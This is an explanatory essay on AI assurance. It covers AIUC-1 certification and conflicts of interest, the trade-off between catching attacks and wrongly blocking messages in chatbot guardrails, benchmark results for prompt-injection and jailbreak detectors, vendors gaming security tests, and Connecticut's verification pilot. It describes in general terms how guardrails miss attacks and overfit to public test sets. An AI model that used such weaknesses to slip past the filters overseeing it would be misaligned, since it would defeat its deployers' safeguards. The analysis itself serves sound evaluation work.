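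AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the furniture chain's question than SOC 2 does, because assessors test what an agent does. KPMG (2026), one of the Big Four accounting firms, reported that one of its AI products went through more than 900 technical tests. Some checked for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, and others for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, described thousands of attack scenarios and new tests at least every quarter. A bank whose developer updates its model in April would therefore not have to wait a year for the next test.

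Both descriptions come from companies announcing their own certificates, and 900 questions about a bank's chatbot could still leave out late fees.

Some organisations also have more than one role in AIUC-1. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs gave technical advice on the standard and holds a certificate under it, according to *AIUC-1* (2026), an online reference page. The Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop the standard and lists certificates in its registry. Contributors have a reason to favour requirements that their own products already meet, and AIUC has a reason to set requirements that many paying customers can meet. Some overlap is hard to avoid, though, because a standard needs advice from people who build agents.

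Outside firms such as Schellman provide some separation, because they can disagree with AIUC about whether an agent meets the standard. That separation is weaker if they depend on AIUC for accreditation or new clients. And an outside auditor who applies the criteria faithfully cannot fail an agent for a fault the criteria leave out.

### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

The best argument for AIUC's combination is that an insurer loses money when it passes a dangerous system. Suppose a firm both certifies and insures a bank's chatbot, and earns $30,000 a year in profit from the bank. A bad chatbot adds $60,000 a year to expected claims. If the firm pays all the claims, it would expect to lose $30,000 a year by passing the bad chatbot, so it should prefer to fail the chatbot even if no outsider ever reads the report.

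But a firm can sell insurance without bearing most of the risk. If another insurer covers nine-tenths of the claims in this example, the certifier pays only $6,000 and gains $24,000 by passing the chatbot. The incentive therefore depends on how much of each loss the certifier pays. The other insurer could demand stricter tests, but then it has to judge the quality of the certifier's work, much as the furniture chain does.

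Insurance also makes the certifier care only about losses that lead to claims. If thousands of cardholders each pay a small fee because of the chatbot's advice and never complain, the insurer loses nothing. The insurer could also certify a bad chatbot and raise the bank's premium by $60,000. The higher premium would give the bank a reason to repair the chatbot, but the chain would see the same certificate as before.

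### The offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which sells both the examination and the certification, considers the offering a promising step but warns that better methods cannot make up for an assessor who lacks expertise or independence.

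The pairing fills a gap, because SOC 2 checks data security and AIUC-1 adds tests of the chatbot's replies. One team could also collect evidence about the bank's systems once and use it for both.

However, the AICPA now has a larger interest in the product's success. It already owns the SOC 2 trademark and administers the peer reviews that are supposed to catch bad SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy reports that it has also proposed changes to the criteria that accountants use for SOC 2. If many poor reports came out of the joint offering, strict peer reviews would protect the brand in the long run but immediately embarrass the AICPA and its partner.

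Customers may also be confused about what they are buying. Earlier in 2026 Pawlicki stressed that SOC 2 is an accountant's opinion and not a certification, and objected to vendors who put the same badge on companies with very different examinations. The new offering combines that opinion with a certificate. A furniture chain that sees both names on the bank's website may not know which, if either, covers the chatbot's answers.

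### When combining the work makes sense

Separating every role has drawbacks. An outside auditor must learn how the bank's systems work, and the bank pays for that time. Problems may also be found late. Thoropass, a company that combines compliance software with a licensed audit firm, assigns an auditor on the first day, rather than at the end, when the auditor might reject half the evidence. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, reports that customers complete SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster. Some of that time may be saved by avoiding duplicate paperwork, but the figure does not show whether the auditors find as many faults.

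Without a cheap package, a small company may get no assessment at all, and a platform that gets it to turn on disk encryption and remove former employees' accounts makes the company's customers safer. This is a good argument for selling software and advice together, but a weaker one for letting the seller judge whether they worked.

It is less risky for an auditor to rely on a vendor's evidence than on its judgement. A vendor's platform can pull a list of user accounts directly from a bank's systems, which saves time and is harder to fake than a screenshot. The auditor can then check the list against the bank's own records, choose which accounts to examine and write the conclusion. The same division would work for a guardrail. Its vendor could hand over every past attack and the guardrail's logs, while an outside tester chose new questions that the vendor had not seen.

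The outside tester would still work for the bank, so the division removes self-review but not the client-pays problem. Someone also has to insist on the division. In September 2026 the White House and several large AI developers agreed to an accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess the developers' safety controls. Desai points out that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could have its controls assessed by the same firm that designed them and still claim to have kept its commitment.

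## Why guardrail vendors compete on low false-positive rates

An outside tester can measure how often a bank's guardrail makes mistakes, but the bank must decide which kind it would rather accept. A guardrail that stops more harmful messages usually blocks more harmless ones too. Customers complain when a guardrail blocks an ordinary question, but hardly anyone reports a harmful message that got through. Vendors therefore have a reason to sell guardrails that rarely block harmless messages, even if they catch fewer harmful ones.

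### A score and a threshold

Suppose the bank's guardrail scores each message's risk from 0 to 1 and blocks any message that scores above a threshold. A customer writes that someone has stolen their card and is spending their money, and the message scores 0.4 because it mentions theft. A thief politely asks the chatbot to confirm the address on a stranger's account, and that message scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 lets both messages through, and any threshold low enough to block the thief's message, such as 0.3, also blocks the customer's.

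Some products let the deployer adjust the threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guardrail with a continuous sensitivity control, while Amazon and Google offer a few fixed levels. Wavestone, a consultancy that advises companies on security, tested each of those fixed levels in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. Higher sensitivity caught more malicious messages but also blocked a larger share of harmless ones.

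A guardrail's false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks, and its detection rate is the share of harmful messages it catches. A vendor can lower the false-positive rate by building a model that better distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones, which is hard, or by raising the threshold for blocking, which is easy but usually lowers the detection rate too. A buyer who sees only the false-positive rate cannot tell which the vendor did.

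### A million requests a day

Suppose a phone company's chatbot receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The company can choose between two settings of the same guardrail.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |

By loosening the guardrail, the company avoids 8,991 wrong blocks a day but misses 300 more harmful requests. Let c be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrong block. Loosening pays when

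300 × c < 8,991

so it pays when a miss costs less than about 30 times as much as a wrong block.

Now suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a wrong block in total, but the phone company bears only a fifth of that cost because most of it falls on customers. For the company, a miss then costs only 20 times as much as a wrong block, so it loosens the guardrail. With a wrong block counted as one unit, this cuts the company's daily costs from 11,990 to 8,999 but raises the total cost to everyone from 19,990 to 40,999.

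The company and the public disagree only when the true ratio is between 30 and 150. Below 30, both prefer the loose setting. Both prefer the strict one if the ratio is above 150, because the company's fifth is still more than 30.

This assumes the company bears the full cost of a wrong block. If it also bore only a fifth of that cost, its ratio would return to 100 and it would choose the strict setting. But wrong blocks are harder for a company to ignore, because a customer who cannot get an answer may phone the helpline or leave.

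Misses are also hard to find. Under the loose setting, about one in every 2,500 requests that get through is harmful. An employee who reads 1,000 of the requests that get through has about a one-in-three chance of finding a harmful one. The company could therefore loosen its guardrail, see complaints fall and believe the product had improved.

### The case for blocking less

The phone company may still be right to choose the loose setting. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than real ones. About 92% of the strict setting's alarms are false, compared with 62% of the loose setting's.

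False alarms matter especially when the guardrail flags messages for staff instead of blocking them. Suppose the staff can check 1,600 messages a day. Under the loose setting, they can check every alarm and find all 600 harmful requests the guardrail caught. Under the strict setting, there are 10,890 alarms, and a random 1,600 of them would include only about 130 harmful requests. If the staff started with the highest-scoring messages instead, they would check much the same ones as under the loose setting. People who see that nine alarms in ten are false may also stop taking them seriously.

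The company may even switch off a guardrail that flags too many harmless requests. If the chance of this is more than one in three with the strict setting and zero with the loose one, the loose setting catches more harmful requests on average.

Wrong blocks can also harm customers. Someone who asks how to stop an abusive former partner from tracking their phone uses many of the same words as someone who wants to track a partner. If the guardrail blocks the question, the customer loses urgently needed help. A few such cases could considerably raise the average harm from a wrong block, which would make the loose setting more attractive to the public as well.

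Guardrails can block harmless requests because they react to words without accounting for context. XSTest, a public set of questions that look dangerous, includes "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reported that its own guardrail wrongly blocked 4% of the harmless questions in this set. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that cloud providers' guardrails often misclassified harmless requests to review code.

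Buyers sensibly want a low false-positive rate, but a guardrail that blocks nothing has a false-positive rate of zero. They also need the detection rate to tell whether the guardrail catches anything.

### What independent tests have found

In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh identified 13 security tools for language models, nine of them commercial, but could test only seven because several vendors did not take part. They wrote or generated about 500 prompts, roughly three-quarters of them malicious, and ran them once alone and once with the instructions a chatbot would normally receive. They then ran a public collection called Deepset. The table gives results for four of the tools, with the detection rate first in each cell and the false-positive rate second.

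| Tool | New prompts alone | New prompts with instructions | Public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50%, 5.7% | 71%, 14.0% | 71%, 0.7% |
| LLM Guard | 60%, 12.3% | 56%, 36.3% | 41%, 1.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36%, 6.6% | 48%, 7.4% | 39%, 0% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30%, 8.2% | 32%, 9.9% | 44%, 7.2% |

LLM Guard had the highest detection rate of the four on the first test and the third highest on the final test, while Calypso went from fourth to second. All four blocked fewer harmless prompts in the public collection. Palit and Woods suggest that the collection's attacks were simpler and that vendors may have trained their products on it.

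Speed varied even more than accuracy. On the new prompts, Lakera took less than a tenth of a second per message, Azure about a third of a second and LLM Guard 1.6 seconds. Rebuff, an open-source tool, took 29 seconds. It caught 84% of malicious prompts but also blocked 68% of harmless ones.

The differences between false-positive rates are less reliable than the decimals suggest, because the new set contained only 121 harmless prompts. The gap between Lakera's 5.7% and Azure's 6.6% is a single prompt.

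Downloadable guardrails show the same trade-off. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The Llama Guard models let through 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Since these models are free, pressure from paying customers cannot be the only reason guardrails block so little.

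The most accurate model in Young's test, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the prompts written for the study. It may have seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, because Young wrote them to resemble ordinary professional requests. A buyer who relied on the public score would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on prompts like Young's.

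Specialised guardrails also compete with general-purpose language models, since a deployer can ask such a model whether a message is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that this worked much better than the guardrails on the market. A follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found more mixed results. On ordinary harmful requests and replies, the best systems of both kinds caught 93% to 96%, with similarly low false-positive rates, and the specialised ones were typically about five times faster.

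The general models usually did better on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, but they were slower, and the closed ones cost 10 to 100 times as much. Two specialised detectors did best on prompt injection. None of the three researchers sells guardrails. But they left out borderline messages, so the false-positive rates they measured are probably lower than a deployer with many ambiguous requests would see.

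Cost and delay can rule out the most accurate system. Waibl and colleagues compare two guardrails. The first catches 95% of harmful messages, costs $1 per call and takes three seconds. The second catches 90%, costs a tenth of a cent per call and takes a tenth of a second. At the phone company's volume of a million calls a day, the first would cost $1 million a day and the second $1,000.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

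Vendors publish comparisons in which their own products tend to come first. Some advertise a low false-positive rate. Alice (2025), which sells a prompt-injection detector, reports a rate of 5.4% for its product in a test of six. NeuralTrust says its guardrail catches 92% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

Most test sets contain far more harmful messages than real traffic does, so a product with these false-positive rates can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones in use. Alice also reports that 89% of the prompts its product flagged were harmful, a measure called precision. Its figures imply that the product detected about 83% of harmful prompts, in a test where roughly a third of prompts were harmful. At the phone company, where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same product would catch about 830 harmful requests and block 54,000 harmless ones, reducing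 its precision to 1.5%. TrueFoundry, also a vendor, used test sets that were about half harmful in *Benchmarking LLM guardrail providers*.

The mix of messages can even reverse a ranking of products. GuardionAI, another vendor, ranks products in its *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* by F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate and is low if either is low. The table applies the benchmark's published error rates to the phone company's million requests.

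| Product | F1 in GuardionAI's test | Harmful requests caught, out of 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked | F1 at the phone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 86.3% | 846 | 162,837 | 1.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 43.0% | 279 | 23,976 | 2.2% |
| Google Model Armor | 18.7% | 107 | 46,953 | 0.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 57 | 2,997 | 2.8% |

GuardionAI's ModernGuard drops from first to third, and Amazon's product rises from last to first, although it misses 94% of attacks. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrong block, ModernGuard would do more harm at the phone company than no guardrail, because it would wrongly block 163,000 requests. If one request in ten were harmful, ModernGuard would be by far the best of the four. These calculations assume that each product makes errors at the same rate in real use as in the test, and real customers' questions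 may well be easier than the test questions.

GuardionAI's ranking also shows that not all vendors compete on low false-positive rates. Its own product ranks first despite having the highest false-positive rate in the table, because F1 gives more weight to detection when a test contains many attacks. The large cloud providers fit the prediction better, since their guardrails blocked little in this test and missed many attacks. But the test was run by a competitor, and no study seems to have measured how much vendors adjust their products to avoid complaints.

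Results for Amazon's guardrail vary widely between tests. In GuardionAI's test, it caught under 6% of attacks. NeuralTrust reports that its own guardrail beat Amazon's by 18 percentage points, which implies that Amazon's caught about 74% of the jailbreaks. Wavestone found that the guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google each stopped between 95% and 97% of the prompts from an automated attack tool. The three tests used different attacks and possibly different versions and settings, so all three figures could be correct. NeuralTrust at least compared products at the same false-positive rate, so a vendor could not win just by choosing a stricter threshold.

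Independent researchers also report conflicting false-positive rates. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrails, found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe content. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on requests related to the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and found that neither ShieldGemma nor LLM Guard blocked any harmless ones. In Wavestone's test, LLM Guard at its default settings treated every prompt as harmless. A guardrail that does this has no false positives, but it also catches no harmful prompts.

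Some tests cannot detect over-blocking. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares guardrails on 19 groups of tests and notes that seven contain no harmless messages. A guardrail that blocked everything would get full marks on those seven.

A guardrail may also score well because its makers trained it on the test data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector from Protect AI got a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. The second result is less concerning if those prompts were mostly plain harmful requests, which a prompt injection detector may not be designed to catch. Even tests with new prompts overstate how well a guardrail protects against determined adversaries, because adversaries change their approach after failing and a fixed test does not include those later attempts.

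### Security products had the same trouble

Buyers of ordinary security software have struggled for decades to judge how well it works. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on interviews with more than 100 security and business leaders, 90% of whom thought the technology was less effective than it should be. One head of security said that after buying a product, they had to "cross our fingers and hope the technology will work". Garrison, which sells security technology, paid for the report author's time. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is failing due to ineffective technology* reports that few buyers outside government used detailed independent tests.

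Debate Security compares this to the used-car market in a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Guardrail buyers differ slightly because they can see wrong blocks but not misses, which gives vendors a reason to reduce wrong blocks. Vendors may not know much about the misses either. *The Market for Silver Bullets*, an essay on the economics of security, argues that sellers also lack information, partly because attackers actively look for weaknesses.

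Antivirus vendors have found several ways to influence the results of independent laboratory tests. In 2015 three laboratories withdrew their certifications from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, saying it had submitted a version that used a rival's detection engine but gave customers a different version by default. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reports that the laboratories expected the customers' version to protect less well and probably raise more false alarms. Qihoo denied supplying a different version, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. Soon afterwards another Chinese vendor, Tencent, lost certifications for tuning its products to the tests, as iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reports.

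A vendor can also supply the test used to evaluate its product. In 2017 the antivirus company Cylance gave a potential customer 48 files, and its product flagged all of them as malicious while competing products missed some. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* reports that seven of the files were harmless. A customer who trusted the labels would have counted all seven false alarms as correct detections. Cylance said it had altered real malware to make it unfamiliar and had sometimes broken it by accident.

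Each side accused the other of bias. A Cylance executive called some testing organisations "pay-to-play" and said they would do whatever a vendor wanted. A founder of the laboratory AV-Comparatives replied that Cylance trusted only the sponsored test whose method it could dictate, according to Low (2017), which reposts an Ars Technica article. Both sides had a commercial interest, and both complaints describe a real weakness of tests that vendors pay for.

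In 2016, the security company CrowdStrike hired the laboratory NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately, but ended the arrangement over the quality of the tests. It complained, for example, that NSS Labs treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then obtained the product through a reseller and tested it anyway. CrowdStrike sued, but a judge refused to block publication, and the report, published in February 2017, gave Falcon a poor grade.

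When NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled in 2019, NSS Labs retracted its test result and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS Labs' admission that the test was incomplete and that the product's prevention features had not been switched on. The settlement was confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraction was due to a bad test and how much to the cost of a lawsuit.

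NSS Labs had also accused CrowdStrike, two other vendors and a standards body of conspiring to avoid independent tests. It said that vendors' licences kept it from buying products to test, and that under a draft standard, vendors would have learned in advance how it would test them. A judge dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs had not shown harm to the market. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that by then NSS Labs had removed the names of low-scoring vendors from its 2019 results, which its chief executive called "promote, not demote". Buyers could no longer tell whether a missing product had scored poorly or had never taken part.

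Non-profit testers can lose participants too. MITRE, an American research organisation, runs yearly evaluations in which it imitates real hacking groups and records what each product detects. Vendors choose whether to take part and know in advance which threats to expect. In 2024 MITRE added more harmless background activity and began recording how many alerts each product raised. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that some vendors responded by using special settings that turned all kinds of noise into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. These vendors accepted more false alarms when they thought detection would earn them more credit.

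About 30 vendors took part in MITRE's evaluations in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to focus on their products. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, said taking part required a lot of staff time and conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard. CrowdStrike stayed in, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) also quotes one of its engineers calling the tests "vendor theater".

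In 2024 about two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack activity. In 2025 the average was close to 100%. Techzine points out that the weaker participants had left, so a buyer who compared the two averages would greatly overestimate how much products had improved.

Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and other vendors have since joined PIVOT, a new programme run by the British company SE Labs. Its testers follow each attack from start to finish to distinguish products that stopped it from those that only detected it. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, and analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence before then.

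### What a buyer would need to see

Most of what a guardrail buyer needs already exists somewhere, since vendors and testers have to collect it to produce their headline figures. To compare products, the phone company would need:

- detection and false-positive rates at several thresholds, including the default, with every product tested on the same messages
- the number and source of the harmless messages, and how many were deliberately tricky
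- results on messages that vendors could not have seen before the test
- the version and settings tested, and whether customers receive the same ones
- the delay and cost per message
- who paid for the test, who chose the messages, and whether vendors could withdraw or hide their results

Testers need many harmless messages to confirm a low false-positive rate. A guardrail that wrongly blocks none of 300 harmless messages could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, like the phone company's strict setting. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless messages with no wrong blocks.

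The testers should also publish disputed cases. AV-Comparatives runs a separate test for false alarms, and its latest report (AV-Comparatives, 2026) describes vendors who defend a false alarm by pointing out that other products flag the same file. It rejects this argument because products may be copying each other. It is often harder to tell whether a message to a chatbot is harmful than whether a file is, so buyers would need to see some of the messages and judge the labels for themselves.

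The phone company has to supply the remaining figures itself. It can estimate its false-positive rate by running a month of old messages through the guardrail and reading a sample of the blocked ones. It also has to estimate how many of its requests are harmful and how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. With those figures it can calculate how much harm the errors at each setting would do.

If the company bears only a fifth of the harm from a miss, that calculation will still favor the loose setting. But better published data could help the people who bear the rest. An insurer or a business customer could ask which threshold the company uses, look up the detection rate at that threshold and insist on a stricter one.

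## Who pays when an assured system fails

The phone company could save money by loosening its guardrail because its customers bore most of the harm from a miss. A company can also deliberately shift liability, using a contract, a certificate or a legal protection to make someone else bear the loss without reducing the harm. Some American states have passed or considered laws that help AI companies in court if they have been careful or hold an outside assessor's approval, and a federal bill would protect the assessors.

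### When a certificate is cheaper than care

Suppose a deployer expects its AI system to do $1 million of harm next year and would have to pay for all of it. A new law cuts liability by 40% for any deployer with a certificate. The deployer can buy only the certificate for $50,000 and prevent none of the harm, or spend $300,000 on testing, repairs and the certificate and prevent 30% of it.

| | No assurance | Bare certificate | Real work and certificate |
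|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Harm to other people | $1 million | $1 million | $700,000 |
| Deployer's total cost with the legal protection | $1 million | $650,000 | $720,000 |
| Harm that victims pay for themselves | $0 | $400,000 | $280,000 |
| Deployer's total cost without the protection | $1 million | $1.05 million | $1 million |

With the protection, the bare certificate costs the deployer $70,000 less than the real work. Without it, the real work costs $50,000 less than the bare certificate but the same as doing nothing, so full liability gives this deployer only a weak reason to be careful.

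A much smaller protection would have the same effect. The real work costs $250,000 more than the bare certificate and prevents $300,000 of harm, so it saves the deployer money only if they would otherwise pay for more than five-sixths of that harm. Any protection above about 17% therefore makes the bare certificate cheaper for the deployer.

Many victims never claim compensation, which makes matters worse. If only 30% of the harm led to payments, the deployer would expect to pay $300,000 with no assurance. With the legal protection, the bare certificate would lower its total cost to $230,000, while the real work would raise it to $426,000. A bank whose cardholders seldom complain about late fees might still want the certificate but would have almost no financial reason to fix the chatbot.

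The result changes if a deployer can get the certificate only by doing the real work. It then chooses between paying $1 million and $720,000, and the same 40% protection prevents $300,000 of harm. Whether such a law is a good idea depends mostly on what a company must do to qualify.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can shift liability without any special law. Suppose the bank's chatbot wrongly tells 20,000 cardholders that skipping a payment costs nothing, and each pays a $50 late fee. The bank refunds the $1 million and then tries to recover it from its suppliers.

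In this invented case, the developer's contract caps its liability at the $120,000 the bank paid it that year. The guardrail vendor's contract disclaims any promise that its filter would catch every harmful reply, so the bank has little to claim from the vendor. The assessor's contract caps its liability at its $50,000 fee. Even if the bank proves that the developer and the assessor were both careless, it recovers at most $170,000 and bears the other $830,000.

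A cap can be reasonable. A developer that earns $120,000 from a customer can't insure that customer's whole business at the same price, and the bank decided what the chatbot would talk about. But a cap on an assessor's liability also weakens the assessor's incentive to be honest. In the earlier honesty condition, a lenient assessor stood to lose $3 million if someone exposed it. If its client can claim back only the fee, a 2% chance of exposure adds $1,000 to the expected cost of leniency, and the rest of the incentive has to come from the assessor's concern for its reputation.

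An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, can shift the cost further. The assessor's contract might require the bank to pay if an outsider sues the assessor. If the furniture chain then won $200,000 from the assessor, the bank would have to cover it, and the assessor would lose nothing as long as the bank could pay.

Indemnities can also protect the bank. A developer might promise to cover claims over its model's replies, except when the customer has changed the chatbot's instructions. Most banks would have written their own instructions, so the exclusion could leave them without cover.

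The assessor may also limit who can rely on its report, for example by stating that it is for the bank's use only. If the chain sees only the certificate, it may never learn of the restriction. This helps the assessor, since the bank values the certificate mainly because outsiders believe it.

Unlike the cardholder, the chain has some power to negotiate protection. It could ask the assessor to sign a letter accepting responsibility to the chain up to a stated amount, or require the bank to cover the chain's losses if the certificate proves wrong. The bank's promise is probably easier to get, and it gives the bank a reason to want an accurate assessment.

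### When an outsider sues the assessor

Assessors in other fields have faced lawsuits, including the certification company TÜV Rheinland over PIP breast implants and the security company Trustwave after payment-card breaches. For AI, the hard cases will be those in which the injured person didn't hire the assessor.

The argument for restricting such claims is sensible. An assessor can't know how many people will rely on a certificate that the bank puts on its website, so one mistake on a $50,000 job might lead to thousands of claims. Assessors facing that risk would have to charge far more or turn the work away. But if outsiders can never sue, the assessor owes nothing to the people the bank bought the certificate for.

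Even where the law allows a claim, the outsider has a lot to prove. A wrong result does not prove that the assessor was careless, since even the strict assessor in the earlier example passed some inadequate chatbots. The failure must also fall within the scope of the assessment. The chain can at least show that it relied on the certificate, because it demanded one, but most cardholders have never seen the certificate.

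Even when a claim succeeds, someone has to be able to pay it. If a small specialist firm has $200,000 and the claim is for $1 million, the victims can recover at most $200,000 from it. The firm also can't lose more from a $10 million claim than from a $200,000 one. Liability is therefore a stronger deterrent for a large accountancy firm than for many of the specialists that sell AI assurance, unless the specialists carry insurance.

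### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has passed a cautious form of legal protection for assured AI companies in section 47 of the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026). From October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031, the state's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are state-approved private assessors that check AI models against standards for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harm.

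A company with a verified model can show the verification to a court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and the suit concerns a specific harm within the scope that the state approved. Verification doesn't give the company immunity or automatically reduce damages. The company can't use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency, and verification gives it no defence in their enforcement actions.

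Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The developer could tell a jury about the chatbot's verification if it covered dangerous medical advice, but not if it covered only data leaks.

These limits exclude many ordinary AI failures. A late fee is a financial loss, so a cardholder's claim over one would probably not count as a claim for injury or property damage. An IVO may verify that a model protects people's privacy, but the company could not use that verification in a suit only about privacy.

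The evidence could still be valuable in the cases where it applies. If it changed the result in one in five cases that the company would otherwise have lost, it would cut expected liability by 20%, which is more than the 17% at which a bare certificate becomes the better buy in the earlier example.

However, when a company uses its verification as evidence in court, the patient's lawyers can challenge it by asking what the IVO tested, which version of the model it tested and what it left out. An IVO that passes models too easily is therefore more likely to be found out than if its certificates appeared only on websites.

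Connecticut also withdraws the protection from a company that acted recklessly or worse, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The last condition stops a company from getting the certificate and then ignoring the faults, but it would be less useful with a lenient IVO, which might require few corrections.

Read literally, these exceptions would reward a reckless company by lifting the whole rule on evidence, including the part that keeps verification out of the state's enforcement actions. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) gives a more sensible interpretation, that such a company cannot use the evidence at all, but a court may have to settle the point.

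Each IVO proposes its own measures, targets and definition of acceptable risk, so a developer could look for the easiest of five sets of criteria. The department can prevent some of this when it decides which IVOs to approve. It can also remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to address and the failure reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. IVOs must have policies on conflicts of interest and must reassess a model after a major change to its training data or use. But section 47 does not settle who pays the IVOs, so the client-pays problem may remain.

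The state will have little time to learn how the evidence affects injured people. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. In that time, a company would have to get a model verified, the model would have to hurt someone, and the case would have to reach a jury. The suggested criteria for the evaluation include how many companies took part, how well the standards worked and how the pilot affected innovation, but not whether injured people recovered less money.

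### Why descriptions of the pilot disagree

Connecticut passed two versions of the pilot in 2026. The first was section 33 of SB 5, a broad AI bill. The second was in HB 5222, the consumer-protection bill that became the act described above. According to the Office of Legislative Research, HB 5222 repeals and replaces the first version. The office's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the repealed version.

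| | First version (SB 5) | Current version (HB 5222) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | July 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Ends | June 30, 2030 | March 31, 2031 |
| Where the IVO's duties are set out | An agreement with the department | The act itself |
| Who receives the IVO's yearly report | Attorney general | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Where a company can use the evidence | Some private suits, never against the state | The same |

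Under the act, the yearly reports go to the department, but even the official analysis of the current version names the attorney general as the recipient. The act has IVOs check models against standards of good practice, whereas UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) describes the pilot as a way to ensure compliance.

BABL AI, which sells AI audits, tells readers interested in hiring tools that the pilot in SB 5 is relevant to them. But the pilot would probably give an employer little help in court, because someone who loses a job to a biased tool would normally claim discrimination, not physical injury or property damage.

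The Senate amendment that added the pilot to SB 5 also removed a "safe harbor program". A safe harbor usually protects any company that meets set conditions, which would be stronger protection than being allowed to show evidence to a jury.

### Giving credit for tests

The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, explains in *SB 5 in Five* that a Connecticut employer cannot answer a hiring discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool. This prevents employers from shifting liability simply by blaming the software. But a court, or the state commission that hears such claims, may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias.

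This rule gives credit for the work itself, whether or not anyone issued a certificate. If an employer's tests showed that women advanced at 60% of the rate for men, the evidence would probably hurt the employer if it kept using the tool anyway, and should help if it closed the gap. But employers may run the tests themselves and could pick flattering data, which was also possible in New York's audits, so a court would need someone able to spot that.

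Texas gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised framework. A defence can defeat a claim outright, so it protects a company more than evidence that a jury may ignore. The defence is also riskier if the framework mainly concerns policies and procedures, because a company with good procedures can still have a chatbot that misstates fees. California considered legal protection for assured AI companies in SB 813, but the bill failed.

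Colorado has moved away from this sort of bargain. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that merely assisted in important decisions about people, such as hiring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the revised law resembles Connecticut's hiring rules, which require disclosure and written notice instead of audits or risk assessments. Because a company can prove that it sent a notice without hiring anyone to test the tool, such a law reduces both the opportunity for empty certificates and the demand for good tests.

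### A legal shield for assessors

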